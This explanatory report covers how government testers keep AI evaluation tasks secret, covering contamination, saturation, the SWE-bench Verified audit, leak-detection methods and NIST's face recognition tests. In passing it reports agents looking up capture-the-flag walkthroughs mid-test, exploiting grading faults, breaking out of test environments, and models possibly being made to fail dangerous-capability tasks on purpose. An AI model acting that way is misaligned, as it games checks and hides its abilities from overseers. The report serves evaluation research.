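# Secret Test Tasks in Government Evaluation of AI Models: Contamination, Saturation and the Cost of Secrecy

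## Why governments keep AI test tasks secret

A state tester is a government body that evaluates AI models, mostly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The British government launched the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

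UK AISI wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it is not a regulator, that it does not aim to label any system safe, and that developers are responsible for their own release decisions. Developers in Britain take part in testing voluntarily, though in August 2026 the AI minister declined to rule out a legal duty to do so, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The testers publish some of their results but keep many of the underlying tasks secret. A held-out task is one that a tester keeps unpublished so that no model can have trained on it.

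### Why the same tasks come out again and again

Officials want to know how fast a dangerous ability is growing, so testers need to run a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite, on one model after another. In an early example, UK AISI asked models from 2021 to 2023 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet available to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

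Testers may also evaluate the same model several times. Developers save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), and a tester may get one before the model is finished, as UK AISI did in 2025 with a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testing may also continue after release. UK AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that the released version becomes the baseline for judging the next one. Developers also keep changing the released model. They may connect it to web search, let it take in longer text, or let customers train it further. Meanwhile, outside researchers find new ways to draw ability out of a model that has not changed.

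So a good task may face dozens of models over several years, and every use is a chance for it to leak.

### Contamination

Contamination is a model's prior or improper access to test tasks or answers, which makes its score misleading. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 100-task suite on its own skill, but 25 of the tasks have leaked into its training data and it always solves those. It also solves 40% of the other 75, or 30 tasks, so it scores 55%. An evaluator who sees only that score cannot tell that 15 of the points come from memory.

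The calculation assumes that the leaked tasks are about as hard as the rest. The model's score would stay at 40% if the leak covered only tasks it could already solve, and would rise to 65% if the leak covered only tasks it couldn't. An outsider who knows that a quarter of the suite leaked, but not which quarter, can conclude only that a model scoring 55% would have scored between 30% and 55% without the leak.

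If a fraction *c* of the tasks has leaked and a model solves all of the leaked tasks, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, where *p* is its true ability. The leak adds *c*(1 − *p*), so weak models gain most. If a quarter of the tasks has leaked, a model that truly solves 40% scores 55% and one that truly solves 80% scores 85%, which shrinks a real gap of 40 points to 30. A trend line is distorted more when the leak reaches only the newer model because its training data came from a later crawl of the web. If the older and newer models both truly solve 40%, the suite then shows 15 points of false progress.

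The sizes in this example are realistic. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. When researchers tested the same models on an unpublished look-alike set, accuracy fell by up to 13% in some popular model families.

### Saturation

A test suite can also fail without a leak, by becoming saturated. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a test as saturated when performance on it "is no longer a useful differentiator between highly-scoring models". At that point, the best models solve nearly every task.

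Suppose a suite has 50 tasks, and two models have true abilities of 96% and 99%. Chance affects each score, by an amount usually measured with the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* tasks. This is 2.8 points for the weaker model and 1.4 for the stronger one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 3.1 points. The true difference of 3 points is therefore about one standard error, while statisticians commonly want about two before they call a difference real. If each model takes the test once, the weaker one ties with or beats the stronger one roughly one time in four.

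Chance affects scores less near the top of the scale than in the middle, where a model at 50% has a standard error of 7 points. But a score of 96% leaves so little room above it that improvement is hard to detect. Even a flawless successor would score only 1.4 standard errors higher, compared with an unmistakable seven for a flawless successor to the 50% model.

A tester can add tasks. With about 215 of the same difficulty, the 3-point gap would equal two standard errors. Running the same 50 tasks many times is of limited help, because it measures more precisely how the models do on those 50 but doesn't show how they would do on the wider range of similar tasks. NIST draws this distinction in its statistical report AI 800-3. The real solution is to use harder tasks. Secrecy can't replace them, since a model may be able to solve a task it has never seen.

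### How a task gets out

Publication is the obvious way for a test to get into training data. Developers gather training text by crawling the web, so they also collect tests posted on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where researchers share code and data. Excluding the original page is not enough because, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out, copies of a new test soon turn up in other repositories, forum threads and data sets.

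An agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line to work through many steps, can also find the answer during the test. CAISI has seen some models search the internet for walkthroughs of capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises whose solution is a hidden string, and others look up newer versions of the code in a programming task. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a fault in the automatic scoring without learning the answer.

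Testing a model can also expose the tasks to its developer. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls, so the tester has to send the tasks there. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns that developers may store such inputs and train later models on them. UK AISI has listed developers' promises not to log its tests as one protection. Testers can avoid the problem with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, by running everything on their own machines.

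Scores can also leak information, even if the tasks stay secret. Government testers routinely report results to developers, which is much of the point of testing before release. But if a developer submits ten versions of a model, all with a true ability of 50%, and keeps the one that does best on a 50-task suite, that version will score about 61% on average through luck alone. With three versions, the gain is about 6 points. Where a high score means danger, the developer may prefer the lowest-scoring of the ten, which will average about 39%.

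### Which of these routes secrecy closes

In August 2026, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato classified leaks in *Benchmark Contamination* by the remedy each one defeats. In direct contamination, the task itself, in any wording, is in the training data. In derivative contamination, the task stayed private but its source material did not, as when an author builds a secret genetics question from published case reports. The researchers expect the same problem in law and cybersecurity. In temporal contamination, the training data extend past the event the model is supposed to predict. In distributional contamination, the task is new but follows a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Such a model often fails when someone changes the names and numbers. In acquired contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, in files the tester left accessible, on the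 web, or by breaking out of the test environment.

Their central claim is that a private, held-out test set closes only direct contamination. Set against the routes above, it looks like this:

| How the answer reaches the model | Type | Effect of keeping tasks unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and web crawling | Direct | Closes the route |
| Tasks on the developer's servers | Direct | None, if the developer keeps and trains on them |
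| Published source material | Derivative | None |
| Training data later than the event | Temporal | None |
| Over-familiar kinds of task | Distributional | None, though hiding the format makes deliberate practice harder |
| Answers that an agent finds mid-test | Acquired | Partial |
| Scores fed back to developers | No matching type | None |

The claim slightly understates how much secrecy helps against acquired contamination. An agent with a browser cannot look up a task and answer key that nobody posted, so secrecy removes the easiest shortcut. It does not stop the agent from finding a write-up of the underlying software flaw or a solution file in the test environment. On direct contamination, the claim, if anything, overstates how well state testers are protected. It holds "provided the dataset remains isolated", in the researchers' words, and a tester who sends tasks to a closed model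 has already given up some of that isolation.

Feedback from test scores does not fit the types of contamination described by Angulo and colleagues, which they argue cover every path by which information about an answer can reach a model. A score on a hidden suite gives the developer very coarse information about the hidden answers. Under their test, contamination is direct if holding the task out would have prevented the exposure, but here the tester did hold the suite out and the developer still learned the score. Feedback does not fit acquired contamination either, because the learning happens between tests.

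The categories are also harder to apply than their definitions suggest. After practising on other documents, two outside readers applied them to 29 evaluation documents. Their agreement on acquired contamination was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. They mostly disagreed about whether the type applied to a document at all. Agreement on direct contamination was acceptable, at 0.68. The readers found that only 5% of documents fully stated how the evaluator had dealt with direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The sample was small, with 38 documents in all, and drew heavily on a few organisations.

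### The reasons for secrecy

Testers most often say that they keep tasks secret to keep scores valid. NAAIMES advises evaluators that they can lower the risk of contamination by keeping questions, answers or both private. NIST took this approach in July 2026 when it opened a testing programme in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video with data that developers never see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding only the answers gives weaker protection, because a developer with the questions can work out the answers and train on them.

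Some tasks would be dangerous to publish even if contamination were no longer a problem. A question that tests whether a model can help with a weapon, together with the marking guide that describes a good answer, would give a reader some of that help. This is true of many of the UK's biology questions. UK AISI treats information on how to misuse AI systems and remove their safeguards as sensitive, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

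The remaining reason is to stop developers from preparing. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, not just the tasks, "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A developer who knew the topics, the tools and the marking rules could train a model on close imitations without ever seeing a real task. It could also train the model to fail, since a low score is more convenient in a test of dangerous abilities. UK AISI has raised the worry that AI systems might be manipulated to fail particular tasks. Leaked tasks would normally make a model look more dangerous than it is, but this kind of preparation could make it look safer, which is the worse mistake for a government.

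These aims conflict with the rest of the testers' work. Testing before release depends on the developer's goodwill, and UK AISI wants regular technical talks with the developer's own evaluators before and during a test. It has said it must still work out how much to share so that developers trust its results without learning its full method.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a test harder to scrutinize. Anyone can find and report a wrong answer key in a public test, but only the tester, who wrote the tasks, can check a secret suite. Al-Lawati and colleagues accept that private tests prevent leaks but object that they make independent verification harder. NIST suggests that evaluators in general publish transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did, or a representative sample of tasks, and hold back the rest. This helps outsiders spot cheating and uneven test conditions,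 but published tasks are no longer held out, so each sample uses up part of the suite. Evaluators may be unable to publish even a small sample of hazardous tasks.

Secrecy also makes scores harder to compare. Nobody outside can run another model on a secret suite, so they can compare a score only with others the tester chooses to publish. When the suite saturates, the tester has to bring in harder tasks, and Al-Lawati and colleagues note that a changing test makes progress over time difficult to track. If the tasks were public, outsiders could run older models on the new ones and link the old and new scores themselves, but with secret tasks they have to trust the tester's comparison.

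## SWE-bench Verified: how leakage into training data is detected

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Developers soon adopted it as a standard measure of how well their models write software. Outsiders can check it for leaks and errors, which they cannot do with a government's secret suite, but the most thorough check came from OpenAI. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests, and that every leading model OpenAI checked had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions during training.

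### From GitHub issue to test task

On GitHub, programmers report software faults as "issues" and submit repairs as "pull requests". The original SWE-bench, compiled in 2023, pairs resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects with the pull requests that fixed them. A model receives the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. That repair must pass all of a set of automatic tests, which the model never sees. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

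Many of these tasks were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 23% or 33% of the tasks, depending on its scaffold (the tools and prompts that surround a model). Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, solved 62%, or 70% with a custom scaffold. These figures come from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

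### Tests that rejected correct answers

To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3, one of its earlier models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

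In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the repair. For example, the tests for one task from the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The other seven tasks had assorted problems.

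These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the set. That is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model was already within 14 tasks of that, so the test was close to saturated even though the score seemed to leave plenty of room.

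Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, judging strictly to get an upper limit. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and rejected 14. Leakage may have hidden other faults, because a model that remembers the original fix will pass a test that no other correct fix would pass, and the task then looks sound.

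The faulty tests also gave OpenAI its first sign of a leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from Django's release notes.

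Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 points on this test, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen. But it published no scores that exclude the leaked tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the recent gain came from memorization.

### Getting a model to recite the answer

To gauge the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, original human fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details of the task, and it could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information came out each time. Where the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

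All three models reproduced some task material from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task's description and the exact fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames. GPT-5.2 received part of a description that mentioned a missing username, and it wrote a condition that covered a missing username or a missing password. The password check is the evidence of leakage, because anyone could have inferred the username check from the hint.

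The Claude example is weaker evidence of leakage. Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines of code and a comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. But those lines were in the library's public code until the fix removed them, so the model could have learned them from an old copy of Astropy rather than from the benchmark.

A model that recites a repair has seen it, but failing to recite one is very weak evidence that it hasn't, since another prompt might have worked. OpenAI published examples but didn't count how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. It acknowledged that the three models probably differ in ability, so the exercise doesn't rank developers by how much leaked into their training data.

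OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. When models had been questioned about it in the same way, the leaks were fewer and milder, and no model could recite a complete repair. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Searching the training text

The most direct way to find a leak is to search the training data for the test questions. The searcher splits each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and marks it as contaminated if any run appears in the data. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite two developers who did this with their own data. In 2020 OpenAI flagged more than 90% of the examples in some of the tests it used for GPT-3, and Meta later found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, for Llama 2.

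These searches miss questions that have been paraphrased or translated, and they can flag a question that quotes a well-known passage even if the question and its answer never got into the data. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that the methods become less accurate as training sets grow to trillions of words and word fragments. The searches also require the training text, which developers of leading models rarely share.

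Searching training data for the SWE-bench Verified tasks would reveal little. Brand and Denain point out that public data sets already contain GitHub issues and pull requests, and they consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on the code behind the tasks. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that a test's author puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training text for the code and delete any page that contains it. Testers can also use it to check whether a finished model has seen the test.

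tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the check. The tester measures how probable the model finds the canary as a piece of text and does the same for random codes of equal length. A model that has never met the canary should treat it like the others. If the canary comes out as more probable than all of 999 random codes, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000.

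The usual example is the canary in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. It did not keep the tasks out of training data. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, a paper from 2023, notes that OpenAI had found BIG-Bench compromised. Canaries fail for several reasons:

- People copy a question into a forum post and leave the code behind. A developer who deletes every page with the canary still trains on those copies, and the model then passes the check.
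- Articles about canaries quote the BIG-Bench code, so a model may know it without having seen any of the tasks.
- The check needs the probabilities a model assigns to a text of the tester's choosing, and many closed models do not supply them.

tianpan.co argues that most contamination is accidental and that canaries catch it, but offers no figures. No canary could have protected SWE-bench Verified anyway, since the issues and repairs had been on GitHub for years before anyone made a test out of them.

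Authors can also publish their tests more carefully. OpenAI suggests password protection. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends that authors who take data from the web also publish the surrounding page, to help others see whether the answer appeared next to the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues have so far only proposed a more radical method, in which an author would publish just the internal numbers that a model computes while reading a question. Another model could answer from those numbers after a translation step, but the researchers argue that developers could not usefully train on them.

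### Guessing a hidden answer option

A tester can look for memorised multiple-choice questions without access to the training data. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, using a method other researchers published in 2024. They hid a randomly chosen wrong answer, showed the model the question and the options before the hidden one, and asked it to fill in the gap. Only an exact match counted, so they used only questions with short options, such as a number or up to five words.

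The researchers hid a wrong answer because a model might work out the right one without having seen the question. A reader can't tell from a question about interest rates that its writer chose 4.7% as a decoy, so a model that fills in 4.7% has probably seen the question before.

Islam and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with three existing tests and three they had just generated from textbooks. All three models guessed the hidden option far more often on the existing tests. They also got a few right on the new questions, which they could not have seen. The researchers suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, which makes the hidden one easy to guess.

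A raw success rate therefore means little without fresh questions for comparison. Even that comparison isn't conclusive, because the options in the older tests may have been easier to predict. The researchers say only that leakage could explain the difference, and they had a reason to favor that explanation because they wanted to show that their own tests resist contamination. The method doesn't work on tasks without answer options, such as those in SWE-bench Verified.

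### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. If the tasks are dated, a tester can compare the model's score on tasks from before the cutoff with its score on later ones, which it cannot have seen. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that the older tasks leaked into the training data.

The two groups have to be equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. The paper on SWE-bench Multimodal, a related test, reports that a model did better on issues from after its cutoff, the reverse of what a leak would produce. Brand and Denain, who mention the result, think the sample was too small and the later issues may have been easier. The comparison can also wrongly suggest a leak, because later tasks may use new versions of software that the model doesn't know, which would lower its score.

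SWE-bench Verified no longer allows a comparison of a leading model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. All the tasks date from October 2023 or earlier, before the cutoffs of today's leading models. Benchmarks that keep adding problems, such as LiveCodeBench, avoid this.

### Writing a fresh twin

If a test has no unseen tasks, researchers can write new ones that match the public test in style, length and difficulty, then check whether models score lower on them. GSM1k, from 2024, is such a test for the school mathematics set GSM8K. Some model families, including Mistral's, scored up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

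The drop in score from the original to the twin gives a rough estimate of the leak. Suppose the twin is exactly as hard as the original and the model solves every leaked task. If it scores *s* on the original and *t* on the twin, the leaked share of the original is (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). That share is about 39% for a model that falls from 80% to 67%, but only about 21% for one that falls from 50% to 37%. The same 13-point drop implies a larger leak for the stronger model because it would have solved more of the leaked tasks anyway.

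If the twin test set is slightly harder than the original, a model's lower score on it will look like evidence of a leak. A twin also becomes outdated, so tianpan.co recommends the laborious step of writing a new one for each model, with examples that did not exist when the developer froze its training data.

Since GSM1k, researchers have begun to use models to write test questions. Islam and colleagues generated 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to write and check them. Experts spent about 24 minutes per question checking a random sample, and found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine-learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. The questions are new and cover the same textbooks, but they are not an exact counterpart to any existing test. The researchers then tested both models on the questions, which may have favoured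 those models. A government tester that used a closed model to write secret questions would also be sending them to the model's developer.

### Releasing one part and keeping the other

A test's author can also plan for leaks by publishing some of the tasks and keeping the rest private. If the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. The public part then spreads across the web, and a widening gap between newer models' scores on the two parts signals leakage.

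Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried this with a medical test. NOHARM measures how often AI systems give advice that could harm patients, using real cases in which doctors had asked a specialist for help. The researchers released some cases and held back the rest. They then deliberately contaminated two models, giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases in its prompt and training MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, until it had memorised them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems the researchers evaluated showed this pattern.

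The experiment shows that the split detects a model that has memorised the entire public part. A partial leak is much harder to detect. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks without leaked answers and a quarter of the public part has leaked, it scores 70% on that part. For this ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, the tester needs about 180 independent tasks in each part. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they are ten variations on each of only 100 cases, so they provide less information than 1,100 independent tasks would.

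Wu and colleagues also report that scores on the two parts correlated at 0.95 across models. This supports the ranking of the models but is little evidence for or against leakage, because the correlation would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public part.

Their study also found that every model did worse when doctors changed details that should not have affected the advice. A tester who makes the private part of a test by rewording the public part could easily mistake such a drop for a sign of leakage.

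UK AISI could make the same comparison with AgentHarm, a 2024 test it co-wrote of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, if it has unpublished tasks that match the public ones. Other government testers could publish a sample of their tasks, as NIST encourages, and compare scores on the sample with scores on the rest.

### What a state tester can do without the training data

State testers generally have to judge a model from the outside. How much they can do depends on whether they can run it themselves:

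| Method | What the tester needs | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching training text | The training data | Only if the developer also releases its data | Only with the developer's help |
| Canary check | Probabilities for a chosen text | Yes | Only if the developer supplies them |
| Getting the model to recite | The original answers and a model to ask the questions | Yes | Yes, but hints reach the developer |
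| Hidden answer option | Short multiple-choice options and fresh questions for comparison | Yes | Yes, but the questions reach the developer |
| Before and after the cutoff | Dated tasks and a known cutoff | Yes, if the cutoff is known | Yes, if the cutoff is known |
| Twin or private part | Unseen tasks of equal difficulty | Yes | Yes, but the unseen tasks reach the developer |

Canaries work better for a secret suite than for a public one, because nobody writes articles that quote a secret code. A model that recognises the code has almost certainly been trained on the tester's files. Testers who use the reciting method should choose the questioner carefully. OpenAI's version gave GPT-5 every answer, which a government could not do with hazardous tasks unless it ran the questioner on its own machines.

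NIST covers some of this in AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models. It announced the first draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance appears to still be a draft, and NAAIMES was still linking to the first version in its own guidance in July.

In its draft, CAISI advises evaluators to document what each test measures, report the uncertainty in every score and avoid claiming more than the test supports. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI treats internet access as an especially important decision because it can introduce contamination. NAAIMES, which builds on the draft, warns that practice on a test's format alone may raise scores and tells evaluators to read the questions themselves where they can.

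CAISI considers automated tests most suitable for tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI has continued to use, fits that description well. But its stability also made leakage worse, because the same 500 tasks stayed public while developers trained successive generations of models.

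## NIST's face recognition tests: one hidden data set, many submissions

SWE-bench Verified leaked because anyone could download its tasks. In its face recognition tests, NIST keeps the photographs private and has developers send in their software. It has run these tests continuously since 2017 and lets developers submit new versions indefinitely, so it repeatedly tests the same companies' software on the same hidden photographs.

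NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is free and open to organisations worldwide. By September 2022, 296 developers had submitted 814 algorithms for the simplest task, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

### How NIST tests an algorithm

That task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The software turns each photograph into a template, a block of numbers in the developer's own format, then compares the two templates and returns a similarity score. A pair whose score reaches a chosen threshold counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so NIST compares algorithms at the same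 false match rate, such as one in a million.

NIST publishes nearly everything about the tests except the photographs. Developers can read the test plan, the time limits and the exact functions their software must provide, and they can get public samples of some kinds of photograph, including police mugshots. Grother and Ngan (2017), in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, asked only for compiled code, so developers do not have to reveal how their software works. Developers and NIST first run the software on a small set of validation images to check that it gives identical results on NIST's machines.

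To keep the software from sending data out, NIST forbids it to contact a server or open any other connection, and threatens to stop all of an offender's tests and delete its reports. The software must also give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before, which prevents it from learning from the hidden photographs during the test.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) lets developers withdraw only until NIST receives their software. NIST then publishes all the results under the organisation's name, so developers cannot hide a bad one. The main results page lists each developer's two newest algorithms, even if an older one did better, so a lucky score drops off the page after two more submissions but stays in the archive.

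### One submission every four months

A developer may submit to a given track once every four calendar months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) wrote in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the limit exists partly because of the computing power the tests require and partly "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data".

The interval has varied a little, from 120 days when NIST announced the programme in January 2017 to apparently three calendar months by that September. The four-month rule was still in place in April 2025, when NIST last updated its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), where it reserves the right to change the limit at any time. NIST also admitted in *New dataset, and more*, a notice about one of its fingerprint tests, that it had mistakenly let a few organisations submit early.

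At this pace, a developer needs more than six years to make 20 submissions. NIST also requires participants to have a company email address and a real web presence, which makes it harder for one developer to enter under several names.

Readers can roughly count the attempts behind a result because NIST prints the software's version number beside it. In *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023) told developers to start numbering at 000 and add one for each new version they send. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed a result from an algorithm labelled Paravision 020, which would be that company's twenty-first if it skipped no numbers.

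### Why hidden data still wear out

As with any secret suite, the scores leak information, and the simplest way to exploit this is to submit many variants of a model and keep the best. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants on the same 100 hidden tasks, and each has a true ability of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true ability. The highest-scoring variant will therefore score about 59% on the hidden tasks but about 50% on new ones.

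The size of this error depends on the number of variants and the number of tasks:

| Hidden tasks | Best of 3 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.2 points | +9.3 points | +12.5 points |
| 1,000 | +1.3 points | +3.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 10,000 | +0.4 points | +0.9 points | +1.3 points |

Using a hundred times as many tasks cuts the error to a tenth. Going from 20 variants to 100 increases it by only about a third. Real variants also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the error smaller. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from picking the best of 20 halves to about 4.7 points.

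A developer can inflate its score more by using the scores to combine submissions than by picking the best one. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, it could submit 20 sets of random answers. It would keep the sets that scored above 50%, reverse every answer in those that scored below, and take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers would score about 64% without any knowledge of the subject. With 100 sets, they would score about 79%.

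This sort of luck has little effect on NIST's face tests because they use so many photographs. One NIST study of differences between demographic groups used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. If 20 algorithms each had a true miss rate of 0.5% on a test with a million independent pairs of photos of the same person, the luckiest would appear to miss about 0.487%. Pairs that share a person are not independent, so the real effect would be larger, but still tiny compared with 9 points.

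### Rationing the feedback

Two papers from 2015 proposed ways to reuse a hidden test by controlling what comes back from it. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues put a program between the researcher and the hidden data. The researcher also has an open data set drawn from the same source, and the program scores each model on both sets. If the two scores roughly agree, it returns the open score, which the researcher could have worked out alone. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering altogether.

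Most answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the hidden data. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them uncover a gap between the open and hidden scores. In a simulation with random labels, where no model could truly do better than 50%, ordinary reuse of the hidden set produced reported scores above 60%, while the gatekeeper's scores stayed close to 50%.

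With this approach, scores are noisier and the test eventually closes. The tester also has to provide an open set that resembles the hidden one. NIST could do so for some kinds of photograph, but it also tests on child-exploitation images, which it notes are illegal to possess in most jurisdictions. A government with a secret set of weapons questions would have a similar difficulty.

Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* proposes a method for public rankings that announces a new score, rounded, only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise the previous best stays up, and the developer learns only that the new version did not improve by enough.

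If a developer's best score is 50% on a 100-task test that uses the Ladder with a ten-point step, another variant with the same true ability must solve at least 61 tasks to change the ranking. It has less than a 2% chance of doing so by luck, and the chance that any of 20 such variants succeeds is about 30%. But a variant with a true ability of 58% would also fail to change the ranking about 70% of the time. The Ladder makes lucky gains in the best score less likely, but it also hides modest progress and gives no separate estimate for each version.

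Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of tasks, even if developers adapt each submission to the results of earlier ones. Ignoring constants, their bound for 20 submissions is about 42 points on 100 tasks and 2.6 points on a million. These are worst-case figures, and they reported that the method worked well on submissions from a real competition. Still, the bound is too loose to help a tester with 100 tasks much, or to settle a ranking of face recognition algorithms that differ by tenths of a point.

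NIST gives developers much more feedback than either method would allow. Its July 2019 report ran to more than 380 pages and broke down errors by factors such as age, sex, race and country of birth. That detail helps buyers choose software and can help developers fix weaknesses, such as poor results on older people. Tuning does harm when it fits the software to quirks of these particular photographs, and NIST relies on the large number of photographs and the four-month wait to limit this.

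### Changing the photographs

In 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots it had used since February 2017. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explained in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that the new set had more reliable identity labels and covered 17 years, which made it better for studying how ageing affects recognition. They did not mention tuning by developers.

Measured false non-match rates fell substantially, but much of the fall came from correcting the labels. If 0.5% of the pairs labelled as one person actually show two, a perfect algorithm will appear to miss 0.5% of the pairs, and one that truly misses 0.5% will appear to miss about 1%. Correcting the labels halves the second algorithm's measured error without any change to the software. A reader comparing a report from 2018 with one from late 2019 could mistake this for technical progress.

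Only NIST could find these errors, since nobody else has the photographs. Some errors probably remain. Grother's 2026 slides attribute some apparent false matches in a set of 12 million mugshots to people filed under two identities, and others to twins and siblings.

Because NIST holds the software, it can run the same algorithm on the old and new photographs and see how much of the change in results comes from the data. It normally does this only for each developer's two newest algorithms. The participation agreement also lets NIST rerun earlier tests if it finds errors.

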